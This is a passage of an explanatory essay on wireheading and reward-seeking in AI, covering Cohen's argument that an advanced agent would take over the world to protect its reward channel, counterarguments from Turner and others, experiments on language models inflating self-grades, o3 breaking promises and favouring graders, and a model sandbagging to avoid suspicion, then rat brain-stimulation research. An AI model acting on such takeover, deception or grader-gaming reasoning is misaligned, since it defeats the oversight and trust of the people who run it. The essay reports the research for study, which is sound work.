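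3. It has no large built-in bias against the proximal hypothesis.
4. Testing the two hypotheses costs little.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical argument that something is impossible, an agent with a wide enough choice of actions can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at any game that it is possible to win.

Critics of the first assumption say that an agent trained with reward need not be trying to obtain reward, and so need not wonder where it comes from. Cohen asks them to imagine an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it must learn in the early rounds what raises the score and then do that, which Cohen regards as deliberately maximising reward. The example supports his claim for games, but it doesn't by itself show that the agent would treat reward the same way elsewhere. Cohen answers that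 an agent that found the strategy effective in games would at least consider it in other settings, and would discover that it works there too.

Cohen designed an agent that violates the second assumption. It considers many models of the world that fit its experience, and judges each plan by the worst result that any of them predicts. Some model will predict a poor result for an untried plan, such as blocking the camera, so the agent sticks to familiar plans. He thinks developers might also violate this assumption by accident, for example by training agents to stay close to human behaviour.

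Whether the third assumption holds depends on the agent's job. A program that has only played chess can explain its rewards by supposing that it gets them for winning. The rival explanation requires a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records the result, so the program would have no reason to take it seriously. An agent that works in the physical world already has to understand things like computers and cameras, so the proximal hypothesis adds little to what it must learn. One of the interviewers suggested teaching the agent that the paper doesn't count. Cohen imagined a button that the designers press whenever a reward is false. The agent could then conclude that reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button.

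An agent that cares only about its next few rewards, or the rewards in one training episode, would probably violate the fourth assumption, because a test would take up too much of the time it cares about.

The fifth is the least convincing logically, since failing to prove a takeover impossible is weak evidence that it is possible. It is more persuasive when the agent is, by definition, far more capable than the people looking for the proof. Cohen accepts that the right kind of confinement could make it false, such as sealing the AI in a room with its human operator and having it care only about rewards it receives before the door opens.

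One objection to the sixth assumption is that people might be able to use other advanced AIs as guards. Cohen expects the guards to want control of their rewards too, so a stronger agent could win them over by offering them maximum reward forever. Two equally matched agents would have little reason to fight, because the same defences against comets would protect both. The world might then contain several guarded reward channels instead of one.

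Cohen gives a 10 per cent chance that every dangerously advanced agent built by people who take no care to avoid the problem would violate at least one of the assumptions, an estimate he calls optimistic. This is one person's judgement, and the argument is purely theoretical. The argument also applies only to machines capable of taking over the world. Cohen doesn't expect human-level AI to pose this kind of threat, except by helping to build something more advanced.

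### What the resources would become

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls this "infrastructure profusion", where an AI harms people by turning most of the available resources into infrastructure for its goal. The summary in *Superintelligence 12* explains how even a modest goal can have this effect. An AI whose goal is to make exactly ten paperclips can always become slightly more certain that it has made ten, which serves its goal better than stopping. A reward-maximiser can likewise keep becoming slightly more certain that its signal will stay at the maximum, although each further layer of protection adds less certainty than the one before.

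The same notes mention preferences that might avoid the problem, such as aversion to risk, short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil. They also quote the psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubts that intelligent machines would want to take over, because he attributes the desire for domination to natural selection in one species of primate. That is a fair reply to the claim that intelligence automatically brings ambition, but Cohen's agent doesn't need to enjoy power. It takes control only because anything it doesn't control might interfere with its reward.

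The result would be a small device surrounded by a very large amount of protective machinery, including shields, power stations, repair robots, instruments to watch for threats, and computers to plan the next improvement. The argument doesn't require any of this machinery to feel anything. If reward is pleasure, the device might be ecstatic, but nearly all the matter would be there to keep it running. This differs from hedonium, in which nearly all the matter would be producing pleasure.

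### Its own reward and the pleasure of other minds

The return G counts only the rewards that arrive through one agent's channel. Suppose a machine holds its reward at 1 on every step, with a discount factor γ of 0.99, so that its return is 100. If it built a second machine that received just as much, its own return would still be 100. But if reward is pleasure, and a pleasure-maximiser scores each machine by the same sum, the second machine would raise the pleasure-maximiser's total from 100 to 200.

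The second machine might even reduce the first machine's reward. If there were a 1 per cent chance that it would immediately take over the first machine's hardware and permanently cut that machine's reward to zero, the reward-maximiser's expected return would fall from 100 to 99, so it wouldn't build the second machine. The pleasure-maximiser would still build it, because the expected total across both machines would be 199.

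A reward-maximiser can still find other minds useful as helpers. Cohen's essay describes an AI that plans as if nobody could ever press its off switch. It might start a separate "helper agent" to gain power and protect its reward channel, and switching off the original would not stop the helper. The helper would then be a very powerful agent whose only goal was to secure the reward channel of a computer that might no longer be running. It could be the most capable mind in existence, but whether it was happy or miserable would make no difference to the original AI's plan.

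### Copies and successors

The exception would be a mind that the machine counts as itself. Suppose the machine makes 999 exact copies, so that 1,000 machines each receive a reward of 1 per step. If its own reward is the number in the original channel, it still gets 1. If its own reward includes everything received by any machine running its program, it gets 1,000, and every further copy would add to the total. If it expects to continue as one of the thousand without knowing which, its expected reward is the average, which is 1.

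The usual definition of the return supports the first reading, because it contains a single reward for each step. The agent could also test this with an experiment like the one with the sheet of paper, by making a copy, giving the copy full reward, and seeing whether the number in its own channel went up. The number would not go up, so an agent that learned its goal from it would have no evidence that the copy's reward counted.

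Designers could change this by wiring the machines together so that every channel carried the total reward earned by all the copies. Each new copy would then raise the total that every machine received. But that total would still be a number in a channel, and the agent could fake a high one without making any copies.

The agent might benefit from keeping copies of itself as insurance. If it regards a restored backup as itself, and each of three backups independently has a 10 per cent chance of being lost, the chance of losing all three is 1 in 1,000. This is a reason to keep backups far apart, but not to run them. A running copy that cared only about its own channel would be a rival with the same abilities, and the original would probably do better with a helper built to protect the original's channel. An upgraded successor could also be a rival. The agent would have reason to hand over control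 only if it counted the successor's reward as its own, or if the successor's goal was to keep the reward in the old channel high.

Ring and Orseau don't consider copies that run at the same time, but their survival agent has a strict test of identity. Its utility falls to zero as soon as its program differs from the original. An agent that added up reward across all its copies, counting only those that passed this test, could fill the universe with machines, but each would have to carry the full program, including the software for planning and defence. Hedonium, by contrast, would contain only what pleasure needs. A copy cut down to a bare reward register would take far less matter, but it would no longer count as the agent.

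## The case that capable agents would not aim at the reward signal

A machine would have reason to build defences around its reward channel only if it wanted a high number in that channel. There are two reasons to doubt that a capable machine would want this. If its designers give it some other goal, it will probably refuse to exchange that goal for an easier one. If it gets its goals from training with reward, it may come to want the things that earned the reward instead of the reward itself. Either machine could still be powerful and expansive, but what it built would depend on its goals.

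### Judging a plan by present goals

Suppose a household robot plans ahead, and its goal is to have as many clean rooms as possible. It can spend the day cleaning, which should leave five rooms clean, or it can rewrite its goal so that every possible state of the house scores 1,000, and then do nothing. The second plan scores 1,000 by the rewritten goal but 0 by the robot's present goal, because no rooms get cleaned. A robot that compares plans by its present goal will therefore clean the house.

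Tomasik (2014) thinks this difference in timing is roughly what separates agents that wirehead from agents that don't. If an agent scores an action with the evaluation machinery it will have afterwards, it can cheat by installing machinery that scores everything highly. An agent that uses its current machinery will see the same step as a disaster, because it would stop pursuing what it currently cares about. It would also take care not to corrupt its goal by accident.

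Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued more generally that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification and prevent corruption of the systems that measure their utility. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much an agent values it. Omohundro allowed for exceptions. One might be an agent that expects blackmail. It could gain by changing its goals so that giving in became intolerable to it, provided the blackmailers knew about the change.

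According to this argument, an agent protects whatever goal it already has. If that goal is to maximise the number in the reward channel, seizing the channel serves it very well, and the agent has no reason to hold back. The argument counts against wireheading only when the goal refers to something beyond the channel, such as the state of the house.

Bill Hibbard's model-based utility functions are meant to give an agent a goal other than its reward signal by scoring its model of the world instead of its raw inputs. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he illustrates the idea with his own reason for not becoming a methamphetamine addict. He can predict from his model of the world that addiction would stop him valuing his health and his wife, and he values both now. The design requires an accurate model, but Hibbard points out that an agent with an inaccurate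 one has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, he might shoot himself while drying his hair if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

Tomasik explains in a similar way why people would refuse an experience machine that made them believe that they and their families were perfectly happy. He writes a parent's utility as the parent's own happiness plus half of each child's, with further terms for other people. Suppose a parent of two has a happiness of 6 and each child has 8, so the total is 6 + 4 + 4 = 14. The machine would raise the parent to 10, but the neglected children would fall to 2 each, for a total of 10 + 1 + 1 = 12, so the parent stays out. Once inside, the parent would believe the children were happy, but that belief plays no part in the decision. Someone who cared only about their own happiness would go in.

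Tomasik isn't sure he is right, and says he has heard of real AIs that wireheaded themselves. A simple learner can also get stuck without understanding anything, like a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a bulb forever. An intelligent agent can't keep its machinery unchanged, because it has to revise its beliefs and software to become more capable. It can use its current version to check each revision, but it could still miss a subtle error.

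Tomasik expects that an AI with almost any goal about the outside world, rather than about its reward signal, would still spread into space, if only to gain computing power and protect itself.

### Learning a goal from the reward

Giving a machine a goal about the world can be difficult. A programmer can define checkmate, but "make people happy" is much harder to define, especially as a formula over the internal states of a neural network. Reward avoids this difficulty because people only have to give a high score when they like the result. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, tried to keep this convenience while removing the incentive to wirehead. They built on value learning, which they credit to a 2011 paper by Dewey. A value learner starts without knowing its true utility function and treats its observations as evidence about it, and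 Everitt and Hutter's version uses the reward as that evidence.

Treating reward as evidence is not enough by itself. In one of their examples, a chess-playing agent is unsure what its trainers want. It assigns a 2/3 probability that they want it to win, which would make a loss worth −1, and a 1/3 probability that they want it to lose, which would make a loss worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. The agent can also rewire its sensor to read +1 whatever happens.

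If the agent loses on purpose and rewires the sensor, it will see a loss followed by a reward of +1, which fits only the second hypothesis. The agent can foresee that it will become certain that losing is good, so it values this plan at 1, compared with 0 for the neutral position. The plan lets it manufacture evidence for the goal that is easier to satisfy. Everitt and Hutter prove that an unconstrained agent of this kind values every action exactly as an ordinary reward-maximiser would.

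They therefore limit the actions that the agent may consider. The agent keeps two sets of beliefs. B(r | s) is the probability that its sensor will read r in state s, taking into account anything the agent has done to the sensor. C(r | s) is the probability that state s is really worth r, given its uncertainty about the trainers' wishes. It may take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r, in every state s that the action might lead to.

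After an honest loss, both B and C give −1 a probability of 2/3 and +1 a probability of 1/3, so the rule lets the agent consider losing honestly. The rule excludes losing with the rewired sensor, because B then gives +1 a probability of 1 while C still gives it 1/3. Losing honestly has an expected value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

Everitt and Hutter prove that, for any permitted action a, the agent's valuation reduces to

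V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s).

The sum runs over the possible states s and the candidate utility functions u, and weights each state's utility under each candidate by the probability of both. The reward r no longer appears, so the agent gains nothing by faking it. The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives, but it can't plan to learn something convenient. They compare this to checking a fridge for milk. A person learns from seeing the milk, not from deciding to look, and learns nothing about the fridge by holding up a picture of milk while looking.

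The designers only need a way to get the two probabilities from the agent. They don't have to list every way of tampering with the sensor, or find where an opaque network represents the agent's own tampering.

Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation with 20 states, which combined five situations with four sensor conditions: accurate, reversed, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3. The reward-maximiser always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at 3. The constrained agent kept to its permitted actions, which under most settings led only to states with an accurate sensor.

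The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. An agent that acts over many steps would need to keep learning, and judging actions by its present goals can interfere with that. If it simply pursued its current best guess about what its trainers want, it would know that new evidence might lead it to pursue a different guess later, and it might remove its own ability to learn to prevent this. Everitt and Hutter avoid the problem by having the agent value actions by the beliefs it will hold after seeing the reward, but they leave the extension to many steps for later work.

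The designers must also supply starting beliefs about the goal that agree with the agent's predictions of reward whenever the sensor is working properly. In the simulation, two well-chosen states with a properly working sensor were enough to determine these beliefs. It was an open question how to do this robustly for a realistic agent. The rule removes the incentive to tamper but doesn't rule out every accident. In the neutral position, for example, a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test, because a working sensor would also read 0.

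### What reward does during training

Language-model developers mostly adjust a neural network with reward and see how it behaves, rather than writing down a utility function or imposing a rule like Everitt and Hutter's. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that agents trained this way probably won't make reward their main goal.

His argument starts from what reward does to the network. In a basic policy-gradient method, which adjusts the network's policy directly, each action changes the network's weights by

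Δθ = α × G × ∇ log π(a | s).

Here θ stands for the weights and π(a | s) is the probability that the network chooses action a in situation s. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. The return G and a small constant α set how far they move. A return of 10 moves the weights ten times as far as a return of 1 would. This happens whether or not the network predicts G, represents it or has it as a goal.

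Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to get rid of its pleasant associations. He imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The button strengthens whatever processing led the robot to the bin, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Suppose the robot later learns how the button works and considers pressing it. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but the robot has no obvious reason to want that, because its training has strengthened thoughts about rubbish rather than about the button.

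Turner accepts that reward can become an agent's goal. A person who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be may strengthen that thought, and with repetition the person could come to act for the sake of reward. But Turner regards this as one possible path among many. An agent in a blue room could equally well come to care about the wall being blue, and few people would expect that without a specific reason.

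Turner argues that training can keep the agents that get a lot of reward without producing agents that want reward. Evolution kept the organisms that passed on their genes, but it did not produce people who care mainly about passing on genes. Selection for reward also selects for everything that reliably accompanies it. In the vacuum cleaner example, training can't favour dust, dark patches or score over the other two while all three change together.

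Another objection rests on theorems showing that certain algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest possible return. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table of how good each state is and repeatedly passes the value of each state back to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world were extremely rewarding, its value would spread back through the table until the agent set off to get it. But real agents can't try everything, and an agent that did would soon kill itself. Turner concludes that the theorems don't establish whether a real agent would ever discover wireheading, let alone adopt it.

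The reasoning about present goals can also reinforce Turner's argument. A robot that cares about putting rubbish away can foresee that pressing the button would make it care about the button instead, and then nobody would deal with the rubbish, so it has a reason not to press. Turner's colleague Quintin Pope adds that the robot might still want control of the button, to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. From outside, this could look much like a reward-maximiser guarding its channel, although the robot would be trying to keep the button from being used against its goals.

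Turner accepts that AIXI, the idealised agent behind the delusion box, would wirehead. He doesn't think this is much evidence about trained networks, because AIXI maximises reward by definition and he knows of no real training method that approaches it in the limit.

### How a trained agent could come to want reward

In 2023, Turner added a note that his essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour without building an explicit model of the environment for planning. Critics reply that such methods can still produce a network that itself learns and plans.

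Suppose a network must choose between two levers, and only the left one gives reward. If it receives no information about its past rewards, training can teach it to pull left every time. If the engineers then freeze its weights and move the reward to the right lever, it keeps pulling left. This network fits Turner's account well. Now suppose the engineers give the network a memory, feed it its history of pulls and rewards, and train it while the reward moves back and forth many times. Once its weights are frozen, it still changes levers after a few pulls without reward. The outer training method was model-free, but it produced a network that tracks reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it.

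Cohen's argument about unfamiliar video games relies on the same possibility. Neither case shows what the agent would do if it could edit the score. A network that tracks the payouts of levers may use those payouts only as information about the levers, and may never take into account the counter that records them.

Some systems pursue reward in a more literal way. A Go program such as AlphaGo searches through possible moves and favours those with the highest estimated chance of winning, which is what its reward measures. Reward can reasonably be called the target of that search. But the program's model contains only a board and stones, so the search can't find ways to get reward outside the game. A planner that could model its own computer, and that chose plans by their predicted reward, would be a much better candidate for wireheading.

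Training an agent on many different tasks might strengthen reward-focused thinking. An agent trained to solve mazes, write sonnets and fix software would use its maze-solving skills only in mazes, but an interest in reward would be useful in every task. Turner acknowledges this possibility but replies that the same training also favours agents that simply care about the tasks they do.

Language models raise a further problem, which Turner said he had not yet tried to analyse. The robot with the button learns about rubbish long before it learns about reward, but a language model has already read about rewards, graders and wireheading before its reinforcement learning begins. That training can therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

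The evidence from people is also mixed. Turner believes that people are like reinforcement learners in relevant ways, and that most have weaker values concerning reward alongside their other values. He concedes that, if forced to choose, most people would give up a pizza to keep the pleasure of eating it, unless they needed the food. Most would still not abandon their children for that pleasure.

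Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. This is a test of behaviour, so an agent can pass it even if nothing inside it explicitly represents reward. Cheating on a task isn't enough to pass, because an agent may cheat out of habit or because it wants the task to look finished.

### Why the length of an episode matters

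Even an agent that wants reward may want only some of it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from 2026, describes a family of possible motives that would make an AI do well in training. The classic reward-seeker wants high reward on its current episode, which the essay defines as the set of actions that share a reward with its current action. An episode can include several conversations if they together determine one reward. It can also be only part of a conversation. If a model writes code and then gets a separate reward for reviewing it, the writing and the reviewing belong to different episodes.

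A different kind of agent cares only about the return on its current action, counted from that action onwards. Language models usually get one reward at the end of an episode, so (without discounting) every action has the same return, and this agent behaves just like one that wants reward on the whole episode. The two can behave differently if engineers also score individual actions. Suppose an action would lower its own score by 0.2 and raise the next action's score by 0.5, and each score counts only towards the return on its own action. An agent that wants reward on the episode would take the action for a net gain of 0.3, but an agent that wants the return on its current action would refuse because it would lose 0.2. The essay suggests that this more selfish agent may be less likely to take over the world, because no single action would be enough and its later actions would not serve the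 same goal.

The family also includes an agent that wants to influence how the AI behaves once people are using it. That agent would give up reward if that made its developers more likely to deploy it, so it isn't a reward-maximiser.

For an agent that wants reward on the episode, large-scale action can pay only if the episode lasts long enough. Suppose an episode has N steps and the agent can earn an average reward of r per step by doing its job. Taking over would use up K steps without any reward, and would succeed with probability p. Success would bring a reward of 1 on every remaining step, and failure would bring nothing. The takeover is worth attempting if

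p × (N − K) > r × N.

With r = 0.4, p = 0.8 and K = 1,000, the gamble is worth taking only if the episode lasts more than 2,000 steps. If doing the job already earned 0.9 per step, the gamble would not be worth taking however long the episode lasted. When the only reward comes at the end, the agent must finish taking over before the reward arrives.

In the essay's example, an AI that receives its reward after building one training environment probably couldn't disempower humanity in that time. Takeover would be a much more plausible strategy if the AI treated its whole deployment as a single episode. Agents in different episodes might also cooperate, which would weaken the protection that short episodes give. According to the essay, it is also quite uncertain what a reward-seeker would do in deployment if no reward existed there. The AI might act as though it were still in training.

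Rebuilding the universe takes a far longer time horizon than taking over the Earth. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so an agent whose episode ends on Friday gains nothing from matter on the far side. It could still cause a catastrophe before Friday, but it would have reason to rebuild the galaxy only if it expected the episode to last many thousands of years, or if its goal extended beyond the episode.

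### Language models that grade themselves

The most direct recent experiment on reward channels gives a model control of its own score. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. Each training run had 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

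The experiment had three conditions. In the control runs, the reward was an external score for the model's answer. In the "honest" runs, the model also graded its own answer, but this grade did not affect the reward. In the "selfgrade" runs, the model's own grade was the reward. The honest and selfgrade runs used the same prompts, so a difference between them should come from using the grade as the reward.

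On summarisation, Llama's reward in the selfgrade runs rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control runs. Grade inflation, which Africa and Ting define as the average grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 on summarisation when the grade controlled the reward and about 0.55 when it didn't. On film reviews it was only about 0.20 even when the grade controlled the reward. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can game its score and still do the task.

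The summarisation figure may be too large because its accuracy measure, ROUGE, counts words shared with a reference summary, and a good summary may share few of them. Even the control model scored only about 0.20, so a model that graded itself fairly could still seem to have inflated its grade. The comparison with the honest runs is more informative, and leaves about 0.37 to be explained by the link with reward.

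It doesn't follow that the models wanted reward. In the selfgrade runs, the training method strengthened high grades directly, just as it would strengthen correct sums if those earned reward. Turner's account predicts the same inflation. A model could learn to write "1.0" without knowing that the grade was its reward, or that it was in training. Africa and Ting also prove that manipulation is the best policy when it can always secure full reward and honest work always earns less. Their proof identifies the behaviour that brings the most reward, but not what a network that has learned the behaviour is aiming at. They also caution that larger models might refrain from manipulation or do it more subtly.

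### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To find out whether a model acts for the sake of reward, researchers need to change what it believes about reward and see whether its behaviour changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this with OpenAI's o3, a 2025 reasoning model, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They used versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that trained it only for capabilities and included no safety training.

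They first wrote large numbers of artificial documents, in the style of news articles, textbooks and academic papers, describing what o3's grader rewards. (A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs.) They then trained the model further on these documents so that it absorbed the claims as background knowledge. Putting the claims in the prompt would have been less reliable, because models can recognise such statements as a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with the users because the graders would reward that.

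The test uses two copies of the model. One copy reads documents saying that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, and that users prefer ordinary loops. The other reads documents saying the reverse. If there were only one copy and it started using comprehensions after reading that the grader liked them, it might want to please the grader, but it might also have inferred that users like them, or be using them just because it had read about them. Both copies therefore read a great deal about both styles. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the "grader gap" as the difference between how often the two copies use the style in question. If the first copy used comprehensions 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap would be 50 percentage points towards the grader's preference.

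On average across 14 coding evaluations and three features of coding style, o3 sided with the grader more as training went on, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and a fictional European regulation, o3's tendency to favour one over the other changed comparatively little. This suggests that training made o3 more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to authorities in general.

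A second experiment used a more serious conflict. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to complete its task. One copy had learned from the documents that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
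|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the early version, both sets of documents pushed the rate well below its earlier level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest, regardless of which set it read. Comparing the copies partly corrects for this. The researchers also found a larger gap late in training on another task, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

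To check the method, the team trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, each copy showed a large gap in favour of the authority it had been trained to please. In a version of the same model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tasks, the mean grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second model trained to cheat, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had not learned to cheat as strongly.

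These results are hard to reconcile with the view that reward only ever shapes fixed habits. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that cheats without seeking reward because it always skips difficult software tests out of habit. Such a model would keep skipping them whatever it believed about its grader. The late version of o3 changed its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader changed, so those beliefs must have partly determined what it did.

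It is less clear that o3 meets Turner's definition. Breaking the promise also completes the task, so the model doesn't have to choose between reward and the task. One published transcript comes closer. The user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The late version reasoned that it should satisfy the grader, and answered 4. However, the researchers picked this transcript because it was striking. On evaluations designed to bring out such behaviour, two versions of o3 mentioned graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. The models therefore took some of these actions without writing any reasoning about graders, and counting only written mentions would miss them.

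A model can also mention graders for other reasons. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model, which gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious. Simply wanting the highest score doesn't explain that, although wanting to avoid a penalty for cheating might. They also cite 2025 experiments in which training models to cheat openly made them behave badly on unfamiliar prompts. The models may have learned to pursue a grader's approval, or they may have learned that they were the kind of system that misbehaves.

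The contrastive test can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification by its developers. While a grader is watching, both do what they think it rewards. In a discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one researcher recalled that people who saw o3's reasoning commonly took the model for "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker" and so found the results less worrying. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* lists measuring how far models want approval as a means as an unsolved problem. If a model that wanted approval as a means escaped its graders' control, it would no longer need their approval, and whatever it built would serve the goal it had been protecting. A model that valued approval for its own sake might try to seize the grading process,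 or might have no clear goal left once nobody was grading it.

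## Whether reward and pleasure are the same thing

A model that wanted its grader's approval for its own sake might still feel nothing on getting it. This possibility challenges one of the five premises in the argument from reward to hedonium, that reward is pleasure. Experiments on the brain suggest that pursuing a reward and enjoying it are separate processes that normally occur together. The premise is appealing largely because rats and people usually seem to enjoy the rewards they pursue.

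### Olds and Milner's rats

In 1953 the psychologist James Olds was at McGill University, planning to study a region of the midbrain that controls sleep. In a 1956 article for *Scientific American*, which HedWeb's *James Olds* reproduces in part, he recalled that an electrode in one rat's brain missed its target and landed in a pathway from an area associated with smell. He put the rat in a large box and gave its brain a mild shock whenever it went to one corner. According to his later review, *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, he more or less expected the rat to avoid the corner, but it kept coming back.

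Olds could steer the rat almost anywhere in the box by giving it a small shock for each step in the right direction. He then gave it no food for a day and put it on a T-shaped platform, with food at the end of each arm and the shock available halfway along the right one. The rat learned to go to the halfway point and always stopped there without going on to the food.

Olds and Milner (1954) published the discovery in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*. In their experiment, rats could stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever. The first rat to try it pressed the lever about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep.

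"Positive reinforcement" means only that a consequence makes the behaviour before it more frequent. But by 1956 Olds was writing about "pleasure centers in the brain", and his review *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (1958) helps to explain why. The rats sought extra stimulation even when they had no obvious need to relieve. This conflicted with the leading theory at the time, which held that animals act only to reduce drives such as hunger, so that reward is just relief from discomfort. It fitted the older hedonistic view that animals pursue pleasure as well as avoid pain.

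Rats with an electrode at the back of the hypothalamus, a small region that helps to control hunger and other drives, often pressed the pedal about 5,000 times an hour. A rat that got no stimulation pressed it about 25 times in its first hour, mostly by accident, and five times or fewer in later hours. Well-fed rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the pedal, and endured more painful shocks than hungry rats would for food.

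To check whether the rats were just stuck in a compulsive movement, Olds had them run a maze to reach the pedal. He timed their first run of each day, before they had received any stimulation that day. The average time fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to 12 seconds on the fourth, so they were evidently learning the way to something they sought.

How long a rat kept pressing depended on where the electrode was. One with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Another, with its electrode further forward, pressed 1,000 times a day whether it had an hour or the whole day to do so.

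All these figures measure how hard the rats worked, and pleasure is one possible explanation. Olds became less sure of that explanation over time. In his final publication, in 1977, he called it an open question whether positive reinforcers had anything like pleasure in common, as Berridge and Kringelbach (2015) recount in *Pleasure systems in the brain*.

### "Liking", "wanting" and learning

Berridge and Kringelbach divide reward into three components: "liking", "wanting" and learning. "Liking" is an immediate reaction in the brain and body to something pleasant. "Wanting" is the motivation that draws an animal towards a reward or a cue for it. Learning supplies the associations and predictions that connect cues, actions and rewards. Berridge and Kringelbach put "liking" and "wanting" in quotation marks because both processes can occur without the conscious feelings the words usually describe.

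| Component | How researchers measure it | Less dopamine | More dopamine |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Liking" | Facial reactions to tastes, alongside people's ratings of pleasure | Little or no change | No reliable increase |
| "Wanting" | Effort, running speed and amount eaten, alongside people's ratings of wanting | Decreases | Increases |
| Learning | Changes in behaviour towards a cue or action after experience | Disputed | Disputed |

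The facial measure works for babies and animals, which cannot describe their feelings. Newborn babies relax their faces and lick their lips when they taste sugar, and show disgust at something bitter. Apes, monkeys and rats react in similar ways. A rat's reaction to the same sugar changes with its appetite, so the reaction reflects more than the taste.

Dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between neurons, was once the leading candidate for the source of pleasure. The neuroscientist Roy Wise proposed this in 1980 but had abandoned the idea by the mid-1990s. One problem was that rats still showed normal "liking" for sugar after researchers reduced their dopamine to about 1 per cent of the normal level. People with Parkinson's disease, who lose much of their dopamine, also rate sweet tastes as highly as other people do. Raising dopamine increases motivation without making the reward more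 pleasant. Mice with a mutation that increases dopamine run faster towards sweet food, but their faces show no extra enjoyment when eating it. Some patients who take high doses of drugs that mimic dopamine begin to gamble or shop compulsively, typically without reporting intense pleasure.

"Wanting" and "liking" can even move in opposite directions. The nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the forebrain, contains a "hotspot" of about one cubic millimetre in rats, where opioid drugs can at least double "liking" reactions to sugar. Dopamine in the same place makes rats "want" to eat as effectively as opioids do, but leaves "liking" unchanged. In a "coldspot" further back, opioids halve "liking" reactions while still increasing "wanting". Researchers are still finding out which regions contain hotspots. In *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026), Murata and Berridge mapped one in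 an area that receives signals about smell.

Dopamine's role in learning is more controversial. Many neuroscientists think it carries a signal that teaches the brain what to expect. Berridge and Kringelbach doubt that this is its main function, and point out that most experiments keep animals at a constant level of hunger or thirst. What an animal has learned about a cue and how much it wants the reward then rise and fall together, so it is hard to tell whether dopamine reflects the learning or the wanting.

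Cocaine is an awkward case for Berridge and Kringelbach's view, because it raises dopamine and people find it very pleasant. They offer two explanations. One is that cocaine also triggers the release of the brain's own opioids, which could produce real "liking". The other is that people may mistake intense "wanting" for pleasure, because the wanting makes everything around them seem attractive. The second explanation is plausible but risky, since it lets a defender of the theory discount reports of pleasure that don't fit.

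### Wanting a cue that was never pleasant

Even if wanting and liking are separate, an animal might want only what it remembers enjoying. Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested this in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. They taught rats that each time a metal lever was briefly pushed into the cage, they would then taste water as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats found the water disgusting and learned to keep away from the lever.

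Robinson and Berridge then depleted the rats' sodium, a state the animals had never experienced. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it. Such intense salt had always tasted disgusting to them, so they could not have been remembering a pleasure.

A simple reinforcement learner would have behaved differently. If it had stored a value of −1 for the lever, it would have had to taste the salt again, and find it better than before, to raise that value. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes an earlier version of the experiment that controlled for this relearning by testing the rats' response to the cue before they tasted any salt in the new state. The rats seem to have combined what they already knew about the cue with their new bodily need.

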